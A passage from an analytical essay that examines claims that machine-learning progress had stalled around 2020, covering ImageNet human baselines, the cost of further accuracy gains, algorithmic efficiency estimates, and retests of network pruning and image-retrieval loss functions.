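The human score most often quoted for ImageNet is a top-5 error rate of 5.1%. It comes from one person, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) reports that five untrained people, given unlimited time and five guesses per image, got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. AlexNet passed that median in 2012, and a ResNet passed the trained annotator in 2015 with an error rate of 4.49%. By these measures, models took three years to go from beginner to expert level and then spent five years above the human range, which would fit the idea that little was left to gain.

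The comparison by Shankar and colleagues is much more careful, and people do better in it. Three of the researchers first judged which of 182,597 distinct predictions that 72 models had made on about 40,000 images were correct. An image could have several correct labels, and 18% of the images in the original set did. After a six-month break, these three researchers and two colleagues trained on other ImageNet images. They studied the classes they found hardest, wrote a labelling guide and asked a dog expert for help with breeds. Over 28 days, each then labelled 2,000 images, half from the original set and half from the one that Recht and colleagues had made.

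| | Original images | New images |
|---|---|---|
| Least accurate person | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Most accurate person on the original images | 97.3% | 96.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% |
| Best model tested | 95.5% | 89.6% |

Each set had 1,000 images, which gives margins of error of one to three points, so the best model was about level with the best person on the original images but clearly behind on the new ones. All five people scored within a point of their original result on the new images, while the models lost five to eight points, even with every valid label counted as correct. This is evidence that the new images are harder for models but not for people, and that images with several valid labels cannot account for the whole drop.

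The labellers were researchers with an interest in the result, and three of them had seen the images before. But the person who labelled the original images most accurately was one of the two who had not.

People made most of their mistakes on animals, especially dogs. On the 590 classes of objects, the best person got more than 99% right on both sets, while the best network got 95% on the first and 89% on the second. Even on the first set, the network made at least five times as many mistakes as that person. Models in 2020 therefore still had plenty to learn about recognising everyday objects, and top-1 accuracy on the original labels was a poor measure of how much. The view that ImageNet scores had reached a cap "at around human level" compares two different measures, because the leaderboard's 88% is a top-1 score on faulty labels and the familiar human figure of 94.9% is a top-5 score.

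### Better training for old networks

The other complaint about ImageNet was that the gains came from tuning rather than new ideas. Two papers from 2021 used newer training methods to retrain ResNet, a 2015 design that researchers still used as a baseline.

In *ResNet strikes back* (2021), Wightman, Touvron and Jégou changed only the training procedure of ResNet-50, the 50-layer version of ResNet, using optimisation and image-alteration methods that other researchers had developed since 2015. The retrained network scored 80.4% without extra data, compared with 76.1% for the public version tested by Beyer and colleagues, so the new procedure removed 18% of the errors. It also beat the older public versions of ResNeXt-101 and of ResNet-152, which has three times as many layers as ResNet-50. *Revisiting ResNets* (2021) combined longer training, altered images and other adjustments with new rules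 for choosing the size of the network. In its experiments, ResNets outperformed EfficientNets, a newer family of designs, at every scale.

This is a problem for claims about particular designs. If a new design is compared with a ResNet-50 at 76.1%, up to four points of its lead could come from better training. Better training may also explain some of the progress in the table of records that seems to come from new architectures.

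It is a weaker argument against progress itself. The retrained network gets more of the images right, and the methods used to retrain it came from research. Some of the improvement also remains when the network is scored on better labels. In one experiment, Beyer and colleagues removed the roughly 10% of training images whose labels a strong model contradicted, let the network predict several classes for one image, and trained it for longer. ResNet-50 gained 2.5 points on the original labels and 1.6 on the new ones.

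AlexNet shows that small improvements can add up to a large one. In a lecture on ImageNet, Ludwig Schmidt, one of Recht's co-authors, lists its ingredients: a simpler rule for when a unit is active, training on graphics chips, two changes to how the layers process their values, switching off random units during training, and training on altered copies of the images. Each added between zero and two points. The basic design dated from the late 1980s, and Alex Krizhevsky spent a year tuning it for ImageNet. Together, this work beat the previous best result by about nine points, though none of it would have counted for much by a standard that dismisses small gains and tuning. In the following year's contest, the vast majority of teams entered networks of the same kind.

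## What further gains on ImageNet would cost

In 2012, AlexNet trained on two graphics chips for five or six days. Noisy Student, the 2019 record holder, trained on about 1,000 of Google's specialised chips for six days. Two papers from 2020 on computing power and accuracy seem to conflict. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) projected that a much lower error rate would cost more money than exists. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the computation needed for a given accuracy halved every 16 months.

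### From a fitted line to one hundred billion billion dollars

Thompson and colleagues reviewed 1,058 papers on five tasks, including ImageNet, translation and question answering. They recorded each model's error rate and looked for two measures of computation. The first is the number of arithmetic operations in a single pass through the network. The second is the computation used in the whole training run, calculated as the number of processors times their speed times the training time. Most papers gave too little detail for either measure, so the ImageNet results use 51 models for the first and 13 for the second.

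They then plotted error against computation with both on logarithmic scales. A straight line on such a plot means a power law:

$$\text{computation} \propto \left(\frac{1}{\text{error rate}}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

With the single-pass measure, the line had a slope of −0.11, so ten times the computation was associated with an error rate about 22% lower. The exponent $\alpha$ is 1/0.11, or about 9, with a 95% range of 7 to 13.9. Halving the error rate therefore takes about $2^9$, or 512, times the computation. With the training-run measure, the exponent was about 14, so halving the error rate takes about 16,000 times the computation.

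Theory also predicts a steep rise in computation, though a gentler one. These networks have more parameters than training examples, so the number of parameters has to grow along with the data. The computation needed for training is proportional to the product of the two, so it grows with the square of the amount of data. Error falls at best with the square root of the amount of data. Computation therefore grows with at least the fourth power of the improvement, and halving the error takes at least four times the data and 16 times the computation.

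The projection starts from an error rate of 11.5%, roughly Noisy Student's, and a training cost of about $1 million. Cutting the error rate to 1%, a factor of 11.5, would multiply the cost by $11.5^{\alpha}$. Cutting it to 5% would multiply the cost by $2.3^{\alpha}$.

| Exponent | Basis | Cost of 5% error | Cost of 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | theoretical minimum | $28 million | $17 billion |
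| 9 | single pass, 51 models | $1.8 billion | $3.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| 14 | training run, 13 models | $116 billion | $7 × 10²⁰ |

The published projection, rounded to powers of ten, is $10¹¹ for a 5% error rate and $10²⁰ for 1%. Hogarth and Benaich put the second figure on their slide as "one hundred billion billion dollars", which is more than a million times the world's yearly economic output. It matches the steepest row of the table, which is based on only 13 models. The middle row is probably too low as a training cost, because it doesn't account for any increase in the number of passes.

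The projection also extends far beyond the data. The error rate fell by a factor of less than four between AlexNet and Noisy Student, and the projection assumes that the same trend continues for a further factor of 11.5. A different curve, in which computation grows exponentially as the error rate falls, fitted the same models about equally well, and on that curve a 1% error rate would cost $10¹¹². The two projected costs differ by a factor of about 10⁹², so neither is much use as an estimate.

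Thompson and colleagues estimated these costs to show how much more efficient methods would have to become. They did not expect anyone to spend that much.

### The falling cost of AlexNet's accuracy

Hernandez and Brown, who worked at OpenAI, fixed the score and measured the cost. They took public versions of well-known networks, trained them from scratch on ImageNet and stopped the count when each one matched AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1%. The computation used is

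$$\text{operations per image} \times \text{images per epoch} \times \text{epochs},$$

where an epoch is one pass through the 1.28 million training images. AlexNet used 0.77 billion operations per image and trained for 90 epochs. EfficientNet-b0, a small network from 2019, used 0.39 billion and got there in four epochs. The saving is $(0.77 \times 90)/(0.39 \times 4)$, or 44-fold. Over the same period, Moore's law (the regular doubling of what a chip can do) would have brought an 11-fold saving.

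The exact saving in computation depends partly on when AlexNet's training is counted as finished. AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy by epoch 62 and gained only 0.3 points in the remaining 28 epochs. If training had stopped at epoch 62, the saving would have been 30-fold. The dollar cost of training fell even faster, because chips and cloud services also got cheaper and programmers used them better. Entrants in the DAWNBench contest cut the cost of training a network to ResNet-50's accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60.

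### How both results can be true

The two results fit into one formula. Let $C_0$ be the cost of reaching error rate $e_0$ today, and $h$ the time in which better methods halve the cost of any given score. The cost of reaching error rate $e$ after time $t$ is then

$$C(e,t) = C_0 \left(\frac{e_0}{e}\right)^{\alpha} 2^{-t/h}.$$

Hernandez and Brown held the error rate $e$ fixed and varied the time $t$, while the projection for 1% holds $t$ fixed and lowers $e$. With an exponent of 9, halving the error rate multiplies the cost by 512. If better methods halve the cost every 16 months, they need nine halvings, or 12 years, to bring it back to its original level. With an exponent of 14, they need almost 19 years. If the published projection and the 16-month halving both held throughout, a lab that never spent more than $1 million would wait about 22 years for an error rate of 5% and 62 years for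 1%.

A field can become much more efficient while each new record still costs more than the last, and this had been happening in AI. According to Hernandez and Brown, the largest training runs of 2018 used 300,000 times as much computation as those of 2012, while better methods made each operation about 25 times as effective on ImageNet. They thought that 25 was probably an underestimate for the most advanced systems, but greater spending and better chips clearly contributed a great deal to the progress.

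Thompson and colleagues also found efficiency gains in their own data. When they added the year to their regression, three years of better methods were worth about as much as ten times the computation, which is faster progress than halving the required computation every 16 months. The exponent stayed at about 9. They wondered whether such savings reach the cutting edge or mainly reduce the computation needed to match older scores. The formula assumes that the savings apply equally to both.

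### Is a solved task always easy to speed up?

The LessWrong commenter who thought that ImageNet scores had reached a cap also dismissed the 44-fold saving. The commenter argued that once somebody has solved a task, training faster on it is trivial, because researchers are working back from a known solution. In the extreme case, anyone can copy AlexNet's finished parameters and skip training. On this view, we can learn nothing about harder problems from such savings.

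Copying cannot explain the result, since every network trained from scratch. When asked to clarify, the commenter then made the more plausible claim that knowing one good solution helps people tune for similar datasets. Such tuning may well explain some of the saving. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the decline in the learning rate during training for nearly every network except AlexNet, and this often made the newer networks look two to four times more efficient. The EfficientNet result also came from a special run with a shortened warm-up phase.

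Other details count against the objection. AlexNet was the only network tuned for AlexNet's accuracy of 79.1%. The other networks' developers wanted the highest final score, and how fast their networks passed 79.1% on the way was a by-product. EfficientNet came from an automated search over designs, where hindsight about ImageNet could have helped most, but it was only 1.8 times as efficient as the best earlier network, which had already achieved the other 25-fold saving.

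The savings don't seem to shrink at higher accuracies, as they should if they came from the task being old and easy. Hernandez and Brown found a halving time of 17 months at ResNet-50's level, close to the 16 months at AlexNet's. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used a different method and found that halving times fell as accuracy rose, from 7.7 months at 60% top-1 accuracy to 6.7 at 80% and 5.4 at 84%. Their estimate drops to less than a month at 88%, mostly because the older designs would be hopeless at that level.

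A solved task is not always easy to speed up. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a survey by Sherry and Thompson of 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. It covered algorithms for problems that were already solved, and around half of all algorithm families had improved little or not at all. On ImageNet, VGG-11, a 2014 network, needed 38% more computation than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy, although its final accuracy was higher.

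The best evidence that the savings carried over to harder goals is that the same designs also set records. EfficientNet-b0 needed the least computation to match AlexNet's accuracy, and its largest relative, EfficientNet-L2, set the ImageNet records of 2019 and 2020. In translation, the Transformer matched a three-year-old system with 61 times less computation, and GPT-3 is also a Transformer. The objection still holds in one respect, since a 44-fold saving on a solved task can't be used to calculate how much computation an unsolved one will need. Hernandez and Brown largely agree, but they expect solved tasks to understate the savings, because the methods that first make a task possible may save far more than later refinements do.

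### What happened to the ImageNet forecast

The record error rate fell to 9.0% in 2022 and then stopped falling. By the power law, getting from 11.5% to 9.0% should have taken between nine and 31 times the computation, or $9 million to $31 million at the prices and methods of 2020. If the cost halved every 16 months, two years would bring it down to between $3 million and $11 million. Teams seldom publish what they spent on a record, so nobody can check this estimate closely, but a large company could easily have paid that much.

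Nobody has reached an error rate of 5%, let alone 1%, but labelling errors explain this better than the price does. About 12% of the official labels are wrong, so getting to 1% would mean reproducing nearly all of the labellers' mistakes, and it is hard to see why anyone would pay for that. So although the result fits the forecast, we can't use ImageNet to find out whether the power law would have held.

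The broader claim, that progress depended heavily on computing power, has held up better. Erdil and Besiroglu extended the same collection of ImageNet models and fitted accuracy to computation, the number of training images and the year, which they used as a proxy for better methods. Each factor's share of the improvement depends on the order in which the factors are added, so they averaged over all possible orders. From AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, better methods accounted for 71% of the improvement and computation for 29%. From ResNeXt-101 to ViT-e, a very large later network, methods accounted for 30%, computation for 42% and extra data for 28%.

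They also estimated that better methods halved the required computation every nine months, with a 95% range of four to 25 months. The range includes Hernandez and Brown's 16 months, so the two estimates are compatible.

### Later estimates of algorithmic efficiency

Most later work concerns language models. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that these had become 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues investigated the sources of that gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Neil Thompson, who led the 2020 study of costs, was a co-author.

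Researchers started with a small Transformer, replaced its modern components with older ones, and measured how much more computation each replacement required. Most of the modern components reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes since the LSTM reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7. Even with published estimates for improvements the researchers had not tested, the total reduction was less than a factor of 100.

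The researchers found the missing gains when they varied the scale. An LSTM needed about eight times as much computation as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher level, and the gap kept widening. If the trend holds up to the amounts of computation used in 2023, switching to Transformers reduces the computation needed by a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing computation between model size and training data contributes a further factor of 3.7, and the smaller improvements contribute 2.6. The product is about 3,400, within a factor of seven of the older estimate. This is a long extrapolation, since the researchers' largest model had 29 million parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. More tuning might also have improved the LSTM's results.

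If Gundlach and colleagues are right, methods have no single rate of improvement, because the rate depends on the reference point. They give the example of a series of ever larger Transformers that all share one improvement worth a factor of two. The series gains 63% in efficiency every year when compared with an LSTM, but nothing after the first step when compared with an ordinary Transformer. AlexNet's accuracy was a single, low reference point.

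The choice of starting model matters just as much in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a December 2025 LessWrong post that estimates how quickly the cost of matching a recent model falls. One commenter objected that the result depended on models such as Grok 3, whose makers had used a lot of computation to make up for inefficient methods. A wasteful first solution is easy to improve on, and that part of the objection about solved tasks is sound.

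| Estimate | Models | Gain per year | Time to halve the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | ImageNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | ImageNet, from 2012 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Ho and colleagues | language, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | language, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | 11 months |
| *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* | language, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 3 months |

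*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which compares models across many tests, estimates algorithmic gains of about sixfold a year. Hernandez and Brown wrote in 2020 that gains of only twofold in five years would have convinced them that algorithmic progress had slowed. Every estimate in the table is far above that rate.

Gundlach and colleagues warn that a limit on computing power could also slow the development of new methods, because a method that helps only at large scale is hard to discover without large experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts their finding about scale but suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to large scale because they expected ever more computing power. In that case, a spending limit might have led them to look for different improvements.

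### Whether anyone could afford it

Pesenti warned in December 2019 that a top experiment cost seven figures and that nobody could afford nine or ten. Within a year, the cost of GPT-3 had probably reached or come close to eight figures. Hogarth and Benaich report a likely budget of $10 million, about twice the LessWrong estimate. In April 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, which is in the nine-figure range Pesenti had said nobody could afford.

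Companies could also afford an experiment costing ten figures. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion. Most of that pays for things other than single training runs, but a $1 billion experiment would be about a thousandth of it. Pesenti had underestimated how much companies would be willing to spend.

He was right that tenfold annual growth could not last. Starting from $10 million in 2020, it would have brought the cost of a top experiment to $10 trillion by 2026. The computation used for notable models has instead grown about fourfold a year, according to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together probably still use less than half of the world's AI computing power, so their computing power can grow faster than the world total if they take a larger share. Once they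 use most of it, the rate at which new chips and data centres are built may limit their growth.

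## Network pruning and image retrieval retested

A trained network can need too much memory and computation to run on a phone. Pruning reduces both by removing some of the network's parameters. By 2020, researchers had been publishing new pruning methods for years. Others had reported large gains in image retrieval, the task of finding the pictures in a collection that are most similar to a given one. Both fields appeared in Hutson's *Science* article, and in March 2020 two groups published papers that checked the reported gains.

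### How pruning works

Nearly all the pruning methods that Blalock and colleagues reviewed follow the same steps:

1. Train the network until its accuracy stops improving.
2. Score each parameter by how much it seems to matter.
3. Remove the parameters with the lowest scores by fixing them at zero.
4. Train the remaining parameters further to recover some of the lost accuracy, which researchers call fine-tuning.
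5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the network is small enough.

These steps turn a network $f(x; W)$ into $f(x; M \odot W')$, where $x$ is the input, $W$ is the set of original parameters, $W'$ is the set of fine-tuned ones, and $M$ is a mask of ones and zeros that keeps or removes each parameter.

The methods differ most in how they score parameters. Magnitude pruning uses a parameter's absolute value, $|w|$. Gradient-based pruning uses $|w \cdot g|$, where the gradient $g$ measures how strongly the training error responds to a small change in $w$. Under gradient-based pruning, a parameter of 0.05 with a gradient of 4 scores 0.2, while a parameter of 0.3 with a gradient of 0.1 scores 0.03. Magnitude pruning would remove the first parameter and gradient-based pruning the second.

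A pruning method can rank all of a network's parameters together (global pruning) or rank each layer's parameters separately (layerwise pruning). It can also remove single parameters or whole groups, such as layers. Removing single parameters usually preserves more accuracy, but most chips run the resulting network no faster. Removing groups, called structured pruning, leaves a smaller network that ordinary chips can run faster.

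### Why the methods were hard to rank

Blalock and colleagues collected 81 pruning papers, all but two published since 2010, which reported results on 49 datasets and 132 architectures. The most common pairing, a VGG-16 network on ImageNet, appeared in only 22 papers. Three of the six most common pairings used MNIST, on which simple models already score above 99%. More than a quarter of the papers compared their method with no other pruning method, and another quarter compared it with just one. Dozens of the methods had not been tested again in any later paper.

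Papers that used the same network and dataset were often still impossible to compare. Removing more parameters usually lowers accuracy, so a fair comparison needs results at several sizes, but most papers gave three or fewer and many gave only one. Some used "pruned %" for the share of parameters removed and others for the share that remained. Estimates of the operations AlexNet needs for one image ranged from 371 million to 1.5 billion. The reported differences in accuracy were often much smaller than one percentage point, and hardly any papers showed how much their results varied between runs.

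The researchers then pruned more than 800 networks themselves, using global and layerwise versions of magnitude and gradient-based pruning, along with random removal. The ranking of the methods depended on both the network and the measure of efficiency. On CIFAR-10, global gradient pruning consistently beat layerwise magnitude pruning with a VGG network but consistently lost to it with ResNet-56. With ResNet-18 on ImageNet, global methods were more accurate than layerwise ones at a given number of parameters, but less accurate at a given number of operations.

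The starting model also affected the results. Blalock and colleagues trained ResNet-56 with two different learning rates, producing two sets of parameters, A and B. Global and layerwise magnitude pruning did about equally well on A, while global pruning did better on B when they removed a large share of the parameters. Many papers try to correct for different starting models by reporting the change in accuracy instead of the accuracy itself. Here that correction made layerwise pruning on B appear to beat global pruning on A, although layerwise pruning never beat global pruning when both started from the same model.

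Chance can have an even larger effect. When the researchers used global gradient pruning to shrink the VGG network to a sixteenth of its size, one random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) gave 88% accuracy and another gave 61%. The difference was this large only near the point where accuracy collapses, but a comparison based on one run of each method at that point could have ranked almost any method first.

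### Whether pruning had improved by 2020

The papers differ in so many ways that their published figures can't show whether newer methods were much better, slightly better or worse than older ones. The study by Blalock and colleagues therefore doesn't support the press claim that pruning had not improved in a decade.

One finding in the study does point towards stagnation, which is that newer methods did not consistently beat older ones on the most common pairings. But this comparison uses the same inconsistent published results, so it is weak evidence. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing how the network was fine-tuned after magnitude pruning affected the results nearly as much as switching to another pruning method. Such variation could easily hide a real gain of half a point.

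The study also found that many pruning methods shrink a network considerably with little or no loss of accuracy, and that light pruning sometimes raises accuracy. Most methods do better than random removal when they remove many parameters. A large network that has been pruned also tends to do better than an unpruned network with the same number of parameters.

Pruning generally helped less than switching to a better architecture, and it helped most on inefficient architectures. Some of the research repeated older work. An influential 2015 paper reintroduced magnitude pruning, which the physicist Janowsky had described in 1989. In several studies, this simple method was still competitive with more complex ones. It is quite possible that better scoring rules had added little, but the 81 papers were too inconsistent to establish this.

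### Later retests of pruning

Later experiments provide better evidence that scoring rules had improved slowly. In *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2023) retested a 2017 method that removes filters, the groups of parameters that detect particular patterns in an image. The method scores each filter by the sum of its parameters' absolute values. Its inventors fine-tuned with a learning rate of 0.001, but many later papers used 0.01, which works much better. Some of the newer methods' apparent advantage could therefore have come from the higher learning rate.

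With a better learning-rate schedule, the old method produced a pruned ResNet-50 that ran 2.31 times as fast as the original and reached 75.24% accuracy on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues compared this with ten published results from 2018 to 2021, none of which had a larger speedup. The old method was more accurate than seven of them, and the other three beat it by at most 0.35 points. But the researchers reran only the old method, so better fine-tuning might have improved some of the other methods too. The results also cover only one network and one kind of pruning.

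Pruning methods for language models have a similar problem. Retraining a large language model is expensive, so researchers have looked for scoring rules that work without retraining. Magnitude pruning can fail badly in these models because a few features have very large values, and even a small parameter attached to one of them can matter. Wanda, a newer method, scores each parameter by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input.

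Wagner, Roux and colleagues (2025), in *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression*, compared the two rules before and after a cheap repair step. The step adjusts one part of the pruned model at a time until its outputs resemble those of the same part in the original model. In this comparison, pruning removed two out of every four parameters, and the scores are average accuracies on seven language tasks:

| Model | Magnitude, no repair | Wanda, no repair | Magnitude, repaired | Wanda, repaired |
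|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 33.3% | 36.8% | 39.3% | 43.1% |
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion | 47.5% | 48.6% | 49.0% | 52.4% |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 41.2% | 59.2% | 61.5% | 61.5% |
| Qwen-2.5, 72 billion | 51.1% | 69.3% | 69.0% | 69.9% |

After repair, Wanda's lead on the largest model shrank from 18 points to less than one. Wagner and colleagues conclude that repair makes the choice of scoring rule negligible, but this is true only of the larger models. On the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, Wanda's lead grew from 1.1 points to 3.3. The repair step is itself an advance, and in another test it matched the accuracy of an ordinary retraining method in 1.4 hours instead of 19. Language model pruning has therefore improved, but at large scale much of the improvement comes from repairing models after removing parameters.

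Pruning may be unnecessary, since people could train a small network from the start. Zhuang Liu and colleagues found in 2019 that for structured pruning of image networks, training the smaller network from scratch worked as well as fine-tuning the pruned one, or better. Wang and colleagues found that this mostly held if fine-tuning used a small learning rate, but not if it used a larger one.

Liu returned to the question with language models as a co-author of Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*. The researchers trained a model with the design of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), removed half of its parameters, and retrained the rest on another 50 billion. They then trained models of the same reduced shape from random starting values, on either the same 50 billion tokens or all 250 billion. The table gives average accuracy on eight tests:

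| Pruning method | What it removes | Pruned and retrained | From scratch, 50 billion tokens | From scratch, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron-depth | layers | 64.4% | 60.7% | 66.2% |
| Minitron-width | channels | 66.3% | 59.9% | 67.5% |
| FLAP | channels | 66.5% | 57.7% | 65.1% |
| Sheared LLaMA | layers, channels and attention heads | 65.9% | 58.4% | 65.3% |
| Wanda | single parameters | 68.1% | 61.6% | 67.2% |

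When both models got 50 billion tokens, pruning won by 3.7 to 8.8 points. This comparison is more relevant to people who can download a large model that somebody else trained. Pruning's advantage shrank as the researchers removed more of the model, and had nearly vanished once they had removed 81% of it.

With all 250 billion tokens, training from scratch beat both versions of Minitron but not Wanda. Xu and colleagues conclude that training from scratch can match structured pruning with the full number of tokens, but that removing individual parameters keeps an advantage. The averages don't fully fit this conclusion, because FLAP and Sheared LLaMA, which are structured methods, also beat training from scratch.

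Some of the habits that Blalock and colleagues criticised were still around in 2026. *Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning* (2026) tests its method partly on MNIST and compares the results with scores copied from earlier papers. *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances* (2026) also uses MNIST, but explains that its new scoring rule had little room to show an advantage there, because magnitude pruning kept 97% of the original accuracy even after heavy pruning. On CIFAR-10, the new rule had 1.41 times the accuracy of magnitude pruning with one network and 0.71 times with another, so testing only one of them would have made the rule look either clearly better or clearly worse.

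### How image retrieval works

Image retrieval systems commonly rely on metric learning, which trains a network to turn each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar images get embeddings close together. To search a collection, the system returns the images whose embeddings are nearest to that of the query image. This also works for kinds of objects that were not in the training data, so the standard tests use half of a dataset's classes for training and the other half for evaluation.

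Much of the research concerns the loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible. The contrastive loss, from 2006, uses pairs of images:

$$L_{\text{contrastive}} = [d_p - m_{\text{pos}}]_+ + [m_{\text{neg}} - d_n]_+$$

Here $d_p$ is the distance between two images of the same class and $d_n$ the distance between two images of different classes. The notation $[z]_+$ means $z$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The loss is zero when matching images are closer than $m_{\text{pos}}$ and non-matching images are further apart than $m_{\text{neg}}$.

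The same two thresholds apply to every pair, which may be a weakness because some classes vary far more than others. The triplet loss instead uses three images at a time: an anchor, another image of its class and an image of a different class.

$$L_{\text{triplet}} = [d_{ap} - d_{an} + m]_+$$

The triplet loss compares the anchor's distance to the matching image, $d_{ap}$, with its distance to the non-matching one, $d_{an}$. The loss is zero once the matching image is closer by at least the margin $m$. If the distances are 0.50 and 0.55 and the margin is 0.10, the loss is 0.05 and training keeps widening the gap between the two distances.

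Researchers proposed many refinements of these two losses, and papers often reported more than twice the accuracy of the contrastive loss.

### Flaws in the reported gains

*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) gave several reasons to doubt those figures. Some papers changed the network along with the loss. One widely cited 2017 paper used ResNet-50, while its rivals had used the older GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet-50 scored 43.5% on a dataset of car photographs, compared with GoogleNet's 33.9%. Other papers used longer embeddings, which also raise accuracy, or altered the training images in more elaborate ways than they described. The code for one 2019 paper froze some of the network's settings during training. According to a comment in the code, this added two points on a dataset of birds, but the paper doesn't mention it.

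Most papers used no validation set. Researchers checked the test score at intervals during training and reported the best one. They also used test scores to choose hyperparameters. Part of the steady rise in published accuracy could therefore have come from fitting the test set.

The older losses also looked worse than they were. Some of their low scores seem to go back to a 2016 paper whose code used only half as many pairs as there were images in each training batch, so it would have used 16 of the 496 possible pairs in a batch of 32 images. The code also set the triplet margin to 1, although the best value is usually around 0.1. Most later papers copied the low scores instead of rerunning the old losses.

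### The retest

Musgrave and colleagues tested 13 losses, plus a version of one that also selects the most useful pairs. They used the same pre-trained network, image alterations, batch size and embedding length for all. For each loss, they ran 50 rounds of Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose which hyperparameters to try next.

Each round used four-fold cross-validation. The researchers divided the training classes into four parts, trained on three, measured accuracy on the fourth, and repeated this until they had used each part once for validation. They did not use the test classes in the hyperparameter search. They then trained ten times with the best hyperparameters and averaged the results.

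The table below gives Precision@1, the share of test images whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same class. CUB200 contains images of birds, Cars196 contains images of cars, and SOP contains images of products sold online. The scores come from joining the embeddings of the four models trained in cross-validation. The last column gives the share of the contrastive loss's errors that the best loss removes.

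| Dataset | Network before metric learning | Contrastive loss (2006) | Best loss tested | Gain | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200 | 51.1% | 68.1% | 68.1% (contrastive) | 0 | 0 |
| Cars196 | 46.9% | 81.8% | 85.5% (CosFace, 2018) | 3.7 points | 21% |
| SOP | 50.7% | 73.1% | 76.2% (ArcFace, 2019) | 3.1 points | 11% |

The published gains had been exaggerated. On Cars196 and SOP, the best loss beat the contrastive loss by 4 to 5% in relative terms, whereas many papers had reported gains of more than 100%. The triplet loss, which in theory fixes a weakness of the contrastive loss, scored lower than the contrastive loss on all three datasets.

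### Was progress in image retrieval flat?

Musgrave and colleagues describe the trend from 2006 to 2019 as "a relatively flat line", but they conclude more mildly that the newest losses do slightly better than the classic ones, and sometimes only as well. "Flat" is fair for CUB200 but too strong for Cars196 and SOP. The 95% margins of error on the scores in the table are less than half a point, so luck in training can't explain gains of three to four points. The gains also don't depend on choosing the best loss separately for each dataset, since CosFace and ArcFace each scored at least 2.7 points higher than the contrastive loss on both Cars196 and SOP, and less than one point lower on CUB200.

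Precision@1 also ignores everything after the first result. If a collection holds ten matching images, a system that puts one of them first and misses the other nine gets the same full marks as a system that finds all ten. Musgrave and colleagues therefore also used a stricter measure:

$$\text{MAP@R} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R} P(i)$$

$R$ is the number of matching images in the collection. If the $i$-th result is a match, $P(i)$ is the share of matches among the first $i$ results; otherwise $P(i)$ is 0. In the example, the first system scores 10% and the second 100%. On this measure, the best loss beat the contrastive loss by 0.2 points on CUB200, 3.2 on Cars196 and 3.0 on SOP. The pattern is much the same as before.

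The dates give more support to the idea of a plateau. ProxyNCA, a loss from 2017, already scored 75.9% on SOP, so nearly all of the gain had arrived by then. On Cars196, the best score rose from 83.6% for the losses up to 2017 to 85.5% in 2018, and none of the 2019 losses beat it. FastAP, a 2019 loss, did worse than the contrastive loss on all three datasets. The shared settings may partly explain this, because FastAP caught up with the other losses on CUB200 when trained with batches of 256 images instead of 32.

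The CosFace and ArcFace loss functions came from face recognition research. According to Musgrave and colleagues, metric-learning papers had consistently left such losses out of their comparisons, although the losses are not specific to faces. Researchers had overlooked some of the best available methods while reporting large gains for others.

The retest measures only progress in loss functions. The contrastive loss in the table was used with a much newer network, pre-training on ImageNet and careful tuning, none of which a 2006 system had. It raised accuracy on Cars196 by 35 points over the pre-trained network, and all the later losses together added less than four. The retest also left out more elaborate training schemes, such as those that generate difficult examples. It therefore supports the claim that new losses had brought little since about 2018, but it doesn't show whether image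 retrieval as a whole had stalled.

*Realigned Softmax Warping for Deep Metric Learning* (2024) extends the test to some newer losses, applying the same evaluation to its own loss and several others, again with ten runs each. According to the paper, a full check would have to cover all recent losses under the same conditions, which it leaves to future research.

### Early stopping in adversarial training

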